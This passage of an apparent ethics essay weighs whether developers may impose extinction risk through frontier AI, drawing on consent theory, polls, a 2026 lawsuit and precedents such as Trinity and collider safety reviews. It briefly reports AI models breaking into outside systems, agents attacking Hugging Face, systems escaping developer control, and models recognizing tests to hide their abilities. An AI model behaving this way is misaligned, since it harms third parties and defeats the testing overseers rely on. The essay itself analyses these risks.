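| Rivals slow down by a year | 18% |
| Rivals slow down by two years | 16.2% |
| A one-in-four chance of an agreement that cuts the risk to 5%, otherwise no change | 16.3% |

The company should stay if leaving would cause a delay of only a month, and leave if the delay would be more than a year. If its own system carried a 15% risk instead of 10%, making it only a little safer than its rivals', a delay of about six months would justify leaving. The prospect of an agreement matters even more. If the company's system carried a 10% risk, it should leave if doing so had more than about a 13% chance of bringing about the agreement, provided it could not do this by staying.

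Nobody has tested this, because no leading company has left the race. Karnofsky predicts that others would welcome a company's exit, which is plausible for competitors who do not believe in the danger. But some of the evidence has changed since he made that prediction. Nolan reports that by September 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for tools to slow AI development, and OpenAI's chief scientist had publicly supported voluntary slowdowns and binding rules. Bengio says that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic gave speeches much like his own at the United Nations. If they meant what they said, at least part of the race is a prisoner's dilemma after all.

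OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training while they investigated incidents in which their models had broken into outside systems. But in late August OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than the best one it had released. An agreement between two American companies would not bind a third company or a foreign government. As in the unilateralist's curse, the competitor least worried about the risk can determine how fast the others move.

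What the company could do outside the race also matters. *A frontier AI company should shut down*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that a company spend its whole remaining budget on safety research and international coordination. Its author thinks that much of this research does not need the newest models, but Carlsmith and Karnofsky think that some of the most valuable work does. This disagreement could be settled more easily than most by listing the safety results of recent years and checking which required a model that only a leading company had.

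These questions have different answers for a single employee, because a company can fill one vacancy much more easily than an industry can replace one of its leaders. An ordinary resignation therefore probably doesn't slow the industry, but a public one may do more. Coxon's announcement drew over 115 million views, according to Axios, and any good it did came from his protest rather than from the loss of his work.

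### If nothing would change

A strict deontologist would tell George to refuse even if his rival is certain to take the job. The rival will then make the weapons, but the wrong will be his, not George's. Like the constraint on Thomson's repentant surgeon, a constraint against making such weapons does not require George to minimize the number that chemists make. Glover discussed a similar saying by the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, that lies may come into the world but not through me. Glover objected that this puts a person's clean hands above the people who will suffer, and the objection has force when the victims would beg George to take the job.

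A deontologist must decide how the constraint covers risk before applying it to the careful company. If she sets a fixed limit of 5%, she must permit the company's 2% chance of killing everyone. If she uses Nagel's suggested threshold of fifty deaths prevented for each person killed, she would almost certainly forbid it. The company prevents four percentage points of risk and creates two, so in expectation it saves only two people for each one it kills. The chance of being first cancels out of this comparison, so under Nagel's threshold the company may take part only if its rivals' systems are more than fifty times as dangerous as its own. If theirs carry a 20% risk, its own must carry less than 0.4%.

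The company can reply that, unlike the surgeon, it makes each person safer if its estimates are right, as a parent does by throwing a child out of a burning building. This is its best reply to a deontologist, who cannot dismiss it by repeating that killing is wrong. But the parent did not help spread the fire, while the company competes in the race it offers to make safer. The parent can also see the fire, while the company's argument depends on its estimates being right.

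Some employees may deserve more leniency than the company. Catholic moral theologians distinguish formal cooperation in a wrong, in which a person shares the wrongdoer's aim, from material cooperation, in which he only contributes to it. They forbid the first and sometimes allow the second if the reason is serious enough. A researcher who tests models for dangerous behavior may be cooperating only materially, even if the company could not sell its models without her. An engineer whose job is to make the models more powerful is harder to excuse, because he aims at the thing that creates the danger. If he concludes that he was wrong to help, he may owe more than his resignation, since leaving won't immediately make the people he endangered any safer.

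## Consent and democratic approval

Researchers who object to the AI race can leave their companies, as Coxon did, but other people who object to the risk have no such option. A company could claim that these people agreed to the risk themselves, or make the very different claim that people in general did.

### Who signs the form

A surgeon who opens a patient's chest without his consent commits a serious assault. If the patient consents, the same cut is permissible, even if it might kill him, because the right not to be cut is his to waive. The surgeon then has to show only that the operation is a reasonable treatment for someone who wants it, not that it makes the world better.

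To give informed consent, a patient has to understand the risk, be capable of deciding and be free to refuse, so a signature alone is not enough. The patient also agrees to one particular operation, not to whatever the surgeon thinks best once the patient is asleep.

Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence to heart surgery is appealing partly because we picture a patient who has consented. Superintelligence would put eight billion people at risk, and so far only its developers have agreed to that. A closer comparison would be a ward where the surgeon must operate on all the patients or none. Some are dying and want him to start now, while others are in fair health and would rather wait for a better surgeon. The dying patients can consent to risking their own lives, but not the lives of everyone else in the ward. About a quarter of the patients are children under 15, and a parent who consents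 for a child is supposed to consider the child's interests rather than the parent's own.

### The veto problem

If the operation needs everybody's consent, one refusal stops it. Suppose each of eight billion people had only a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that they would all agree is

(1 − 10⁻⁹)^8,000,000,000 ≈ 0.03%

Dams, airports and vaccination programs would fail the same test. Häggström thinks technological progress, which has created so much wealth, would stop.

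If approval doesn't require a unanimous vote, the people who vote no are still exposed to the risk. The table assumes that everyone alive votes on a launch with a 10% risk of killing everybody.

| Share of votes needed | People who may have refused | Expected deaths among them |
|---|---|---|
| Just over half | 4 billion | 400 million |
| Two-thirds | 2.7 billion | 270 million |
| 90% | 800 million | 80 million |
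| 99.9% | 8 million | 800,000 |

Hansson, who proposed the fair-system test for risks, thinks we should not call any of these arrangements informed consent, because each of them "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". He is right to be strict about the term, because if a company won 60% of the vote and announced that the public had consented, it would be wrong about the other 40%.

Häggström concludes that the medical idea of consent does not suit engineering projects that affect a whole society. In 2025 he called instead for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is the central issue and voters are well informed about it. His reason is that even if nobody dies, success would probably upend the labor market and transform every part of society. In his later reply to Bostrom, he asked for at least "consent from a solid majority of the world's population".

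These are different proposals. There are no world elections, and an American election would consult only about 4% of the people at risk. Häggström also doesn't say how large a majority must be to count as solid.

The decision rule determines whose attitude to risk prevails. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept from continued AI development. He put his own at 2%, because he thinks AI might save humanity from other threats. If everyone has a veto, the person with the lowest Faust parameter in the world decides, while under majority rule the person with the median one does. If companies are free to launch, the decision is made by the capable developer with the highest Faust parameter.

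A vote also doesn't reflect how much each person stands to lose. In the earlier example, a launch will either kill everyone or add 20 years to every life. If the risk is 30%, the launch raises the life expectancy of anyone with less than about 47 years left. In a country where people live to 80, that means everyone over 33, who would be a majority of voters in most rich countries. They could approve the launch purely out of self-interest, and the children whose prospects it worsened would have no vote.

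### Tacit and hypothetical consent

Some philosophers have tried to justify political power by weaker forms of consent. John Locke argued in 1689 that anyone who lives in a country, or merely travels on its roads, tacitly consents to obey its government. One might similarly say that people who use AI products have accepted the risks of developing them. David Hume replied in 1748 that a man carried onto a ship while asleep does not consent to the captain's rule by staying aboard, since he could leave only by jumping into the sea. Hume's reply is even stronger when the danger covers the whole planet, because no one can leave. People who have never used AI would also be in as much danger as its customers.

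People's silence also counts as consent only if they know what they are accepting. In October 2025 the polling company Roy Morgan asked 1,413 Australians whether AI "presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades", and one in four said yes. The rest do not believe in this danger, so their silence can hardly mean that they accept it.

Hypothetical consent is what a person would agree to if asked. Doctors rely on it when they operate on an unconscious crash victim, because she cannot answer, delay might kill her, and nearly anyone in her position would want the operation. Bostrom's model can support a similar argument, since it calculates what people would choose if they cared only about a long and pleasant life. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) is further removed from people's actual wishes, because it examines what probability of extinction a "benevolent social planner" would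 tolerate in exchange for faster growth.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Even if I would have sold you a painting for $100 on Monday, before I learned its value, you cannot make me sell it at that price on Wednesday. Doctors may operate on an unconscious crash victim because it is in her interest and they cannot ask her, but once she can answer, they must ask. A competent adult may refuse a blood transfusion on religious grounds even if she will die without it. Hypothetical consent can therefore help to show that a gamble is reasonable, but it cannot justify imposing that gamble on someone who has actually refused.

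### Whether a majority can waive a right

Suppose the five patients and the young man vote five to one that the surgeon should take the young man's organs. The surgeon still may not operate. The right not to be killed belongs to the young man, and the others cannot waive it for him, just as they cannot sell his house.

Yet majorities often put dissenters at risk, and hardly anyone objects. A cyclist who voted against a higher speed limit has to share the road with faster cars. People who use the same roads need one limit but disagree about what it should be, and a vote gives each of them an equal say. The result binds the cyclist without his consent because the procedure was fair. This authority has limits, and many constitutions stop a majority from voting away a minority's basic rights.

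A fair vote would therefore answer Coxon's objection that private companies should not make this decision, but it would not show that the people who voted no had accepted the risk. How much that matters depends on the size of the risk. If a launch endangered people no more than ordinary driving does, majority approval would probably be enough. If the launch carried a 10% chance of killing everyone, someone who believes in a right against serious risk should deny that any majority vote could make it permissible. A consequentialist would still see some value in a vote, as evidence of what people want and as a check on developers who overestimate their own judgment.

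### Progress that nobody voted on

No electorate approved the printing press or the car before people began using them, and cars have killed many millions. It may seem unfair to demand permission for AI when no earlier invention needed it.

Part of the answer is that societies gave those inventions a kind of approval later. After people saw what cars did, they kept them and passed laws on licenses and seat belts. They banned lead in gasoline after seeing its effects. Nobody could review an AI launch that had killed everyone, so approval would have to come first. This reply supports seeking approval in advance only for systems that could do irreversible harm, so a great deal of useful AI would not need it.

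Not everyone consents to delay, either. An old man with a failing heart never agreed to wait for a safer version of the technology, and the wait may kill him. If developers need healthy people's consent before risking their lives, then arguably the healthy also need the consent of the sick before holding up a cure. Some AI users have already sued over delay, though as customers rather than patients. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that users in Florida and California accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of illegally restraining competition by publicly agreeing to slow down together.

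Neither launching nor waiting has everyone's agreement, so requiring consent cannot by itself decide between them. Häggström's proposal treats waiting as the default, because a launch would need a solid majority and a delay would not. He could defend this by arguing that a launch might kill people whereas a delay only fails to save them, but that argument relies on the disputed distinction between doing harm and allowing it. He could also point out that voters can later reverse a decision to wait, though that would be too late for those who die in the meantime.

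### The call for public support

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do so safely and controllably. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the political strategist Steve Bannon among the supporters, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* counted more than 50,000 signatures.

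*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes Stuart Russell, a signatory, who describes the statement as "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures". This description leaves out the second condition, public support. Even if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, the ban would continue while the public opposed it. The condition makes sense if people have a right to decide, just as a patient may refuse even a safe operation. But the statement does not specify which public must agree, how anyone would measure its support, or how much support would count as strong.

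The institute also released a poll, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which surveyed 2,000 American adults online between September 29 and October 5, 2025. Respondents first read that "superhuman AI" refers to systems that far exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks, that proponents expect "enormous benefits", and that critics warn of "extreme risks".

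| View of how superhuman AI should be developed | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| It should never be developed | 30% |
| Only after confirming that it can be controlled and made safe | 34% |
| Ambiguous | 16% |
| Through normal business processes, or as quickly as possible | 16% |

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) found that only 5% of Americans surveyed wanted development "as quickly as possible". Max Tegmark, the institute's president, restated this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but that 95% includes the roughly one in ten who would leave development to normal business processes. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, said that AI developers had not asked humanity whether building these systems was acceptable and that the institute had, although its poll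 covered only Americans.

Respondents could also support conflicting policies. Among those who work in AI, 52% backed unrestricted development, but an even larger share backed slow and heavily regulated development, so some must have backed both. When the pollsters asked who should decide about superhuman AI, international scientific organizations and national regulators ranked highest, and the companies developing it came fourth. Many people seem willing to delegate the decision, but they cannot do so on behalf of others.

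### How much risk people would accept

The American poll did not ask what probability of disaster would be acceptable. A 2025 survey of 933 Australians did. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports three main results:

- Half would not accept even a 1% catastrophic risk in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.
- 80% would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI to cut the catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay.
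- 94% expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is one in 30 million per flight.

The first result conflicts with Bostrom's life-expectancy rule. Even if the catastrophe killed everyone, someone with 40 years left would gain

0.99 × 60 − 40 = 19.4 years

from the bet that half of the respondents refused. This is some support for Häggström's guess that an ordinary person would reject even a 1% risk. But the other half did not rule it out, so Decker's guess that everyone would accept some risk is not hopeless either, at least for a benefit as large as immortality.

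The second result would be surprising if advanced AI could end death from disease and aging. A ten-year delay would then lead to about 620 million deaths at the current death rate, but cutting a risk of extinction by 4.5 percentage points would save an expected 360 million people now alive. The respondents may doubt that AI would do so much good, may care about later generations, or may not have thought about deaths during the delay. Noetel's article does not quote the questions, and the answers might change if the wording mentioned those deaths.

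The 94% figure is hard to reconcile with the first result. A 1% risk is 300,000 times the risk of a flight. If the half who did not refuse that risk would all accept it, at least 44% of the sample both demanded airline-level safety and accepted a 1% risk. People seem to tolerate more risk when a question mentions what they would gain.

Opinion may also be shifting. According to the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026), the share of Australians who thought AI's potential benefits to society outweighed its potential risks fell from 45% in 2024 to 34% in 2026.

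All this evidence comes from two rich countries with less than 5% of the world's people. People in poor countries might accept more risk, and Jones's model suggests they have reason to. So nobody knows how Häggström's world majority would vote. Judging by the Australian figures, even a 1% risk would be unlikely to get solid majority support there. A survey that did find such support would be evidence of what people might agree to, but it would not count as their consent.

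### The suit in San Francisco

On November 12, 2026, four American nonprofits sued the leading AI developers. Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division as defendants. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the plaintiffs want a court order barring the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than the best systems they had that day. The order would also bar them from letting AI systems independently carry out or direct research toward such systems.

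The plaintiffs sued under a California law against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that they call unlawful:

- letting AI systems repeatedly improve themselves
- developing AGI or superintelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
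- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

They also accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms the health or comfort of the community.

Much of the plaintiffs' evidence comes from the companies. They quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who in 2025 put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. They also cite a stock-market filing in which Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) quotes their complaint that no other industry may treat its development of unsafe products "as inevitable". This is a reply to the argument the older chemist made to George.

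As of November 13, no court had ruled on the suit and no defendant had filed a response. Governments have brought related cases. Florida has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and Claims Journal reports that OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of breaking the same law the nonprofits cite, over its AI agents' July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. That case is more legally conventional because the attack has already happened.

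Under the unfair competition law, private plaintiffs can sue only if they have lost money or property. This helps explain why the nonprofits claim that the companies' work forced them to divert resources from other projects, as Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. Their standing therefore depends on their own financial loss, although the suit is about a danger to everybody. A judge could dismiss the case because that loss is too small or too indirect, without deciding whether it is wrong to impose the danger.

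If the case goes ahead, the court can decide what the companies knew, whether they broke California law and whether to order them to stop. It would probably decide whether there is a nuisance by weighing the seriousness of the harm against the social value of the companies' work. Even if the plaintiffs won, the ruling might therefore rest on the kind of weighing that defenders of rights reject. A law that expressly permitted the work would probably defeat much of the suit, but it would not make anyone safer or show that the law's opponents had consented.

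A judge cannot consent on anyone's behalf either. Nobody elected the four nonprofits to speak for humanity, any more than they elected the companies.

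## Risks that scientists and governments have accepted

Long before anyone sued an AI company, a few scientists and officials had to decide whether to run experiments that might conceivably kill everyone. They went ahead each time, and the other people at risk had no vote. These decisions show how large a chance of disaster they were willing to accept and how reliable the estimates of that chance were.

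### Setting fire to the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, about eight physicists met in Berkeley, California, to discuss fusion bombs, which would release energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the sun does. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what an atomic explosion would do to the air. If the heat made nitrogen nuclei fuse, the energy they released might make nearby nuclei fuse too, and the reaction could spread around the world. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon head the Los Alamos laboratory, took the idea seriously enough to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, in person.

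Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, described what happened next in a 1991 interview with the journalist John Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. He calculated how easily nitrogen nuclei would react and found the danger "incredibly unlikely". Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed, and Teller later had another physicist, Emil Konopinski, study the problem in detail.

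The calculation compares the rate at which burning air would gain energy from fusion with the rate at which it would lose energy as radiation, which escapes because air is transparent. The fire can spread only if the gains exceed the losses. In a report dated August 1946, Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller deliberately exaggerated the danger, for example by assuming that nitrogen nuclei react far more readily than anyone expected. The losses were still always larger than the gains, but only 1.6 times as large at the most dangerous temperatures, which were above 100 billion degrees. Bethe (1946) estimated that the bombs of the time heated the surrounding air to about one million degrees.

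The report nevertheless ended by saying that the complexity of its argument and the lack of a satisfactory experimental basis made further work "highly desirable". It was dated thirteen months after the Trinity test, the first atomic explosion, on July 16, 1945, so the people in charge of the test did not ignore this warning. Häggström, however, cites the sentence as evidence that the test went ahead despite unresolved doubts. The physicists had reached the report's conclusion during the war on weaker evidence. Teller wrote in October 1945 that the first test had been riskier than later ones would be because the physicists had to extrapolate further from known facts.

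Bethe told Horgan that he was completely certain on the day and worried only that the bomb would fizzle. Enrico Fermi joked about taking bets on whether the atmosphere would burn. James Conant, a senior administrator on the project, was less sure, and the flash lasted so much longer than he expected that he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

### Three in a million

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an account of a conversation with Compton, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. According to Buck, Compton had decided to stop the project if the chance of vaporizing the earth was more than about three in a million. The calculated chance was slightly lower, and the work continued.

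In 1976 Bethe denied that any such probability had ever existed, writing that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that ignition was impossible. In 2000 he suggested that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head". The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, agrees that no meaningful calculation could have produced the figure, but he thinks Compton probably did give it to Buck. As far as Kent knows, Compton never corrected her, although her article made him look as if he had gambled with humanity. Bethe also recalled that Compton had not seen the calculations. So the figure is worthless as an estimate, but Compton may have sincerely meant it as the risk he was willing to take.

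About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million risk meant about 7,000 expected deaths. Buck also quotes Compton as saying it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run the chance of ending mankind. Taken literally, that remark rules out even the small risk that the three-in-a-million figure allows. Germany had surrendered two months before Trinity, so Nazi rule was no longer the alternative. The bomb was expected to end the war with Japan sooner, but Anscombe thought that using it on a city would be murder.

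In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2022) credits the physicists with checking the danger but criticizes the conditions in which they did it. Wartime secrecy prevented outside review, and they had a strong motive to find that the bomb was safe. Ord doubts that one nation, let alone a handful of its scientists, had the right to decide for everyone that the checking had been thorough enough. He suggests that they could at least have asked one team to argue against the test and another to repeat the analysis independently.

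Ord also points out that the same laboratory later made a serious mistake. In 1954 its scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to explode with the force of about five million tons of TNT, but it produced fifteen million because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing. The fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. An error of that size would not have made Trinity dangerous, because the bomb fell short of the dangerous temperatures by a factor of roughly 100,000. An overlooked reaction is more worrying, and the 1946 report acknowledged that the air might burn in some more complicated way that it had not analyzed.

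If an atomic bomb could have ignited the atmosphere, as Teller feared, a German test would have been just as deadly as an American one, so stopping the American project would not have removed the danger. But that risk would have given both sides the same reason to stop. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg never told him for certain whether a chain reaction could be controlled, and that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the thought that the earth under his rule might become a glowing star.

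### Kent's limit

The next such worry concerned the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. Some physicists had speculated about strangelets, clumps of a hypothetical form of matter that might turn every nucleus they touched into more of the same. In the worst case, one strangelet could consume the Earth. A panel of physicists commissioned by Brookhaven wrote the *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* and saw no reason to delay the machine.

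Its main argument was that, in theory, dangerous strangelets probably cannot exist. A second argument, based on observation, was that fast particles from space have been hitting the Moon for 4.5 billion years, in collisions somewhat like those at Brookhaven, without destroying it. The Moon's survival puts an upper limit on how dangerous the collisions can be. A group led by the physicist Arnon Dar derived another limit from the rate at which stars explode.

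Kent multiplied these limits by the six billion people then alive.

| Upper limit on the risk from running RHIC for ten years | Probability | Expected deaths at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| Dar's group, if the Earth is destroyed quickly | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Dar's group, if the destruction takes up to a billion years | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| Brookhaven panel, cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
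| The same, in the panel's first version | 1 in 10,000 | 600,000 |

The figure of 12,000 overstates the death toll in its row, because most people alive would die of other causes first. In the first version of its report, the panel described even the last figure as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", but it withdrew the comment after Kent objected. Dar's group wrote that the collider could run safely for 500 million years, but at the highest risk their evidence allowed, it would have a 63% chance of destroying the Earth in that time.

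Kent stresses that these are upper limits, not estimates, and that the true risk may well be zero. He objects to people using the limits to reassure the public. He doubts that any government would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and he sees no reason to be more relaxed about a risk with the same expected number of deaths. One of the physicists involved thought it "absurd" to multiply such a small probability by the population of the world.

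Kent then derives a limit of his own from British rules on radioactive waste. Those rules do not allow a risk of more than about one in a million per year of an event that would typically kill about five people. If extinction should be no more acceptable for each expected death, the highest acceptable risk is

10⁻⁶ × 5 / (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ per year

which is one in a million billion. Kent also considers counting future people. If ten billion people lived on Earth at any time for another billion years, and each lived for a century, extinction would cost about 10¹⁷ lives. The limit would then fall to about 10⁻²² per year.

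Some of the people involved compared the collider with asteroids, which might have about a one-in-a-billion chance of wiping out humanity each year. They suggested that if we live with that risk, we should accept a smaller one. Kent replies that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that far more die of natural causes. He gives more weight to the objection that he leaves out the benefits of research, including the small chance of a discovery that saves many lives. But he points out that these benefits could only show that the risk was worth taking, whereas the public had heard that it was negligible.

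Kent's comparison with radioactive waste makes more sense for a consequentialist than for a contractualist. Someone living beside a waste site has a complaint about her own risk of one in a million, and a collider that meets Kent's limit would expose her to a risk a billion times smaller. The limit is also hard to apply in practice, because to show that a risk is below 10⁻¹⁵, physicists would need an argument with practically no chance of being wrong, and people do not produce arguments that reliable.

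### When the safety argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this difficulty into a formula. When a report concludes that the probability of a disaster is one in a billion, it gives the probability on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the event that the argument is sound. The total probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

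Suppose the argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of disaster is also one in 1,000. Then

P(X) ≈ 10⁻⁹ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

So the risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

An estimate of a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw is, if anything, too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 medical papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The argument by Dar's group had about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give it a 0.3% chance of failing.

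In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in the Brookhaven argument. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because even if planets were often destroyed, any observers would be living on one that had survived. They corrected for this by considering how late in the history of the universe the Earth formed, and found a risk below one in a trillion per year.

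One can object that a flaw in a proof of safety does not make an experiment dangerous. The second one-in-1,000 figure, the chance of disaster if the argument fails, is a guess, and Ord and colleagues concede that we have very little idea what it should be. If it were one in a billion, the correction would be too small to matter. The formula therefore doesn't establish that the risk is one in a million, but it does shift the burden of proof to anyone who relies on a tiny figure. They have to explain why the world would probably be safe even if the main argument were wrong.

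They applied this to the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the larger machine that the European laboratory CERN was about to switch on near Geneva. If we would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, the risk of disaster must stay below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the safety argument had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster if it was flawed would have to be below 0.15%. They didn't think anyone had justified a figure that low.

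CERN's LHC Safety Assessment Group concluded in its *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) that microscopic black holes "present no conceivable danger". *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study, shows that this went further than the paper the group relied on. In that paper, the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano admitted that they could not guarantee that the Earth would trap such black holes in every scenario. CERN's physicists never published a probability of catastrophe, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), though Mangano once spoke of less than 10⁻⁴⁰.

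The paper was still more reliable than a single proof because it gave three arguments. Giddings and Mangano first argued that any black holes would evaporate at once. If that was wrong, the black holes would probably keep an electric charge, so Earth would already have trapped similar ones made by particles from space, and survived. If that was wrong too, the survival of very dense stars showed that the black holes must grow too slowly to matter. Three independent arguments, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of failure, would all fail only once in a billion cases. These three share some physics and come from the same two physicists, so they add less safety than that, but Ord and colleagues rightly recommend using several arguments.

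### Research on pandemic pathogens

Some laboratories work with viruses that could start a pandemic if they escaped. Estimates of this risk can draw on records of real accidents, yet they differ far more than the estimates for colliders. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the public health expert Thomas Inglesby estimated that each laboratory doing such work on flu had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance per year of causing a pandemic, with an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory per year. The virologist Ron Fouchier, who did such research in the Netherlands, replied that average accident records did not describe a laboratory with precautions like his. He calculated that an infection would spread from his laboratory less than once in 33 billion years.

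The two estimates differ by a factor of at least three million. Suppose there is a 1% chance that Fouchier's argument is flawed, and that if it is, the lowest figure from Lipsitch and Inglesby is correct. The overall risk of a pandemic is then one in a million for each year of work. Their lowest figure assumes a pandemic that kills 20 million people, so the expected toll is 20 deaths per year of work. Even someone who is 99% sure that Fouchier is right should therefore treat the research as dangerous.

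American policy on research that makes pathogens more dangerous has relied on case-by-case judgment. The government stopped funding some of this research in 2014 and resumed in 2017, under rules that required reviewers to find that the benefits justified the risks and that no safer method would work as well. The second requirement adds a test of necessity to the consequentialist weighing, as Walzer did for bombing. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new pause on federal funding for this research until officials had written a stricter policy.

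### What regulators allow

Regulators of ordinary industry do set numerical limits. In 2001 the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) said it would normally regard a yearly risk of death above one in 1,000 as intolerable for a worker. For members of the public who have a risk imposed on them, the limit is one in 10,000. The HSE is usually satisfied with a risk below one in a million. Between these levels, a company must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

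This system combines two kinds of moral reasoning. Above the limit, the HSE normally rules out an activity whatever its benefits, much as a deontologist would. Below it, the HSE weighs costs against safety, though it deliberately favors safety.

Accidents that kill many people at once have separate limits. The most the HSE will tolerate is a one-in-5,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 50 people. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) reports that for accidents with 1,000 deaths, the acceptable risk ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country. The Dutch nuclear industry's limit for an accident that kills 10 people is one in 100,000 per year, and the limit falls with the square of the number of deaths, so an accident that kills 100 people must be a hundred times less likely.

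None of these regulators had extinction in mind, but we can extend their rules to a disaster that would kill eight billion people.

| Rule | Highest acceptable risk of extinction per year |
|---|---|
| HSE limit on the risk to each member of the public | 1 in 10,000 |
| HSE limit for 50 deaths, lowered in proportion to the toll | about 1 in 800 billion |
| Kent's limit, counting only people now alive | 10⁻¹⁵ |
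| Kent's limit, counting future people | 10⁻²² |
| Dutch nuclear rule | about 2 × 10⁻²³ |

The first row differs so much from the others because it is based on the risk to each person separately, which is how ex ante contractualists assess risk. In their view, a one-in-10,000 annual risk of extinction gives each person no more reason to complain than living beside a factory whose risk is barely tolerable, although the expected toll is 800,000 deaths a year.

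### Two percent

A 10% risk over a decade, Hubinger's minimum for AI, is about 1% a year if spread evenly. That is a hundred times the HSE's limit for the public and ten times its limit for workers who chose a dangerous job. It would more than double the average person's chance of dying in a given year, now about 0.8%. If Hubinger is right, AI therefore fails even the most permissive rule in the table.

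Estimates of the risk from AI vary widely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Amodei as putting the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%, though that need not mean everyone dies. *The Economics of p(doom)* attributes an estimate below 0.01% to the AI researcher Yann LeCun. At 0.01%, the expected number of deaths would still be 800,000, more than in any row of Kent's calculations. But nobody derived these figures the way physicists derived theirs, and a tenfold error in either direction would not be surprising.

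The possibility of a flawed argument hardly changes a risk estimate that is already 10%, but it would matter a great deal if a company claimed that its system had only a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a disaster. Developers rely heavily on testing a system before release, and Häggström points out that the results mean little if the system can recognize a test and hide its abilities. The chance that a safety argument based on such tests fails is surely higher than one in 1,000.

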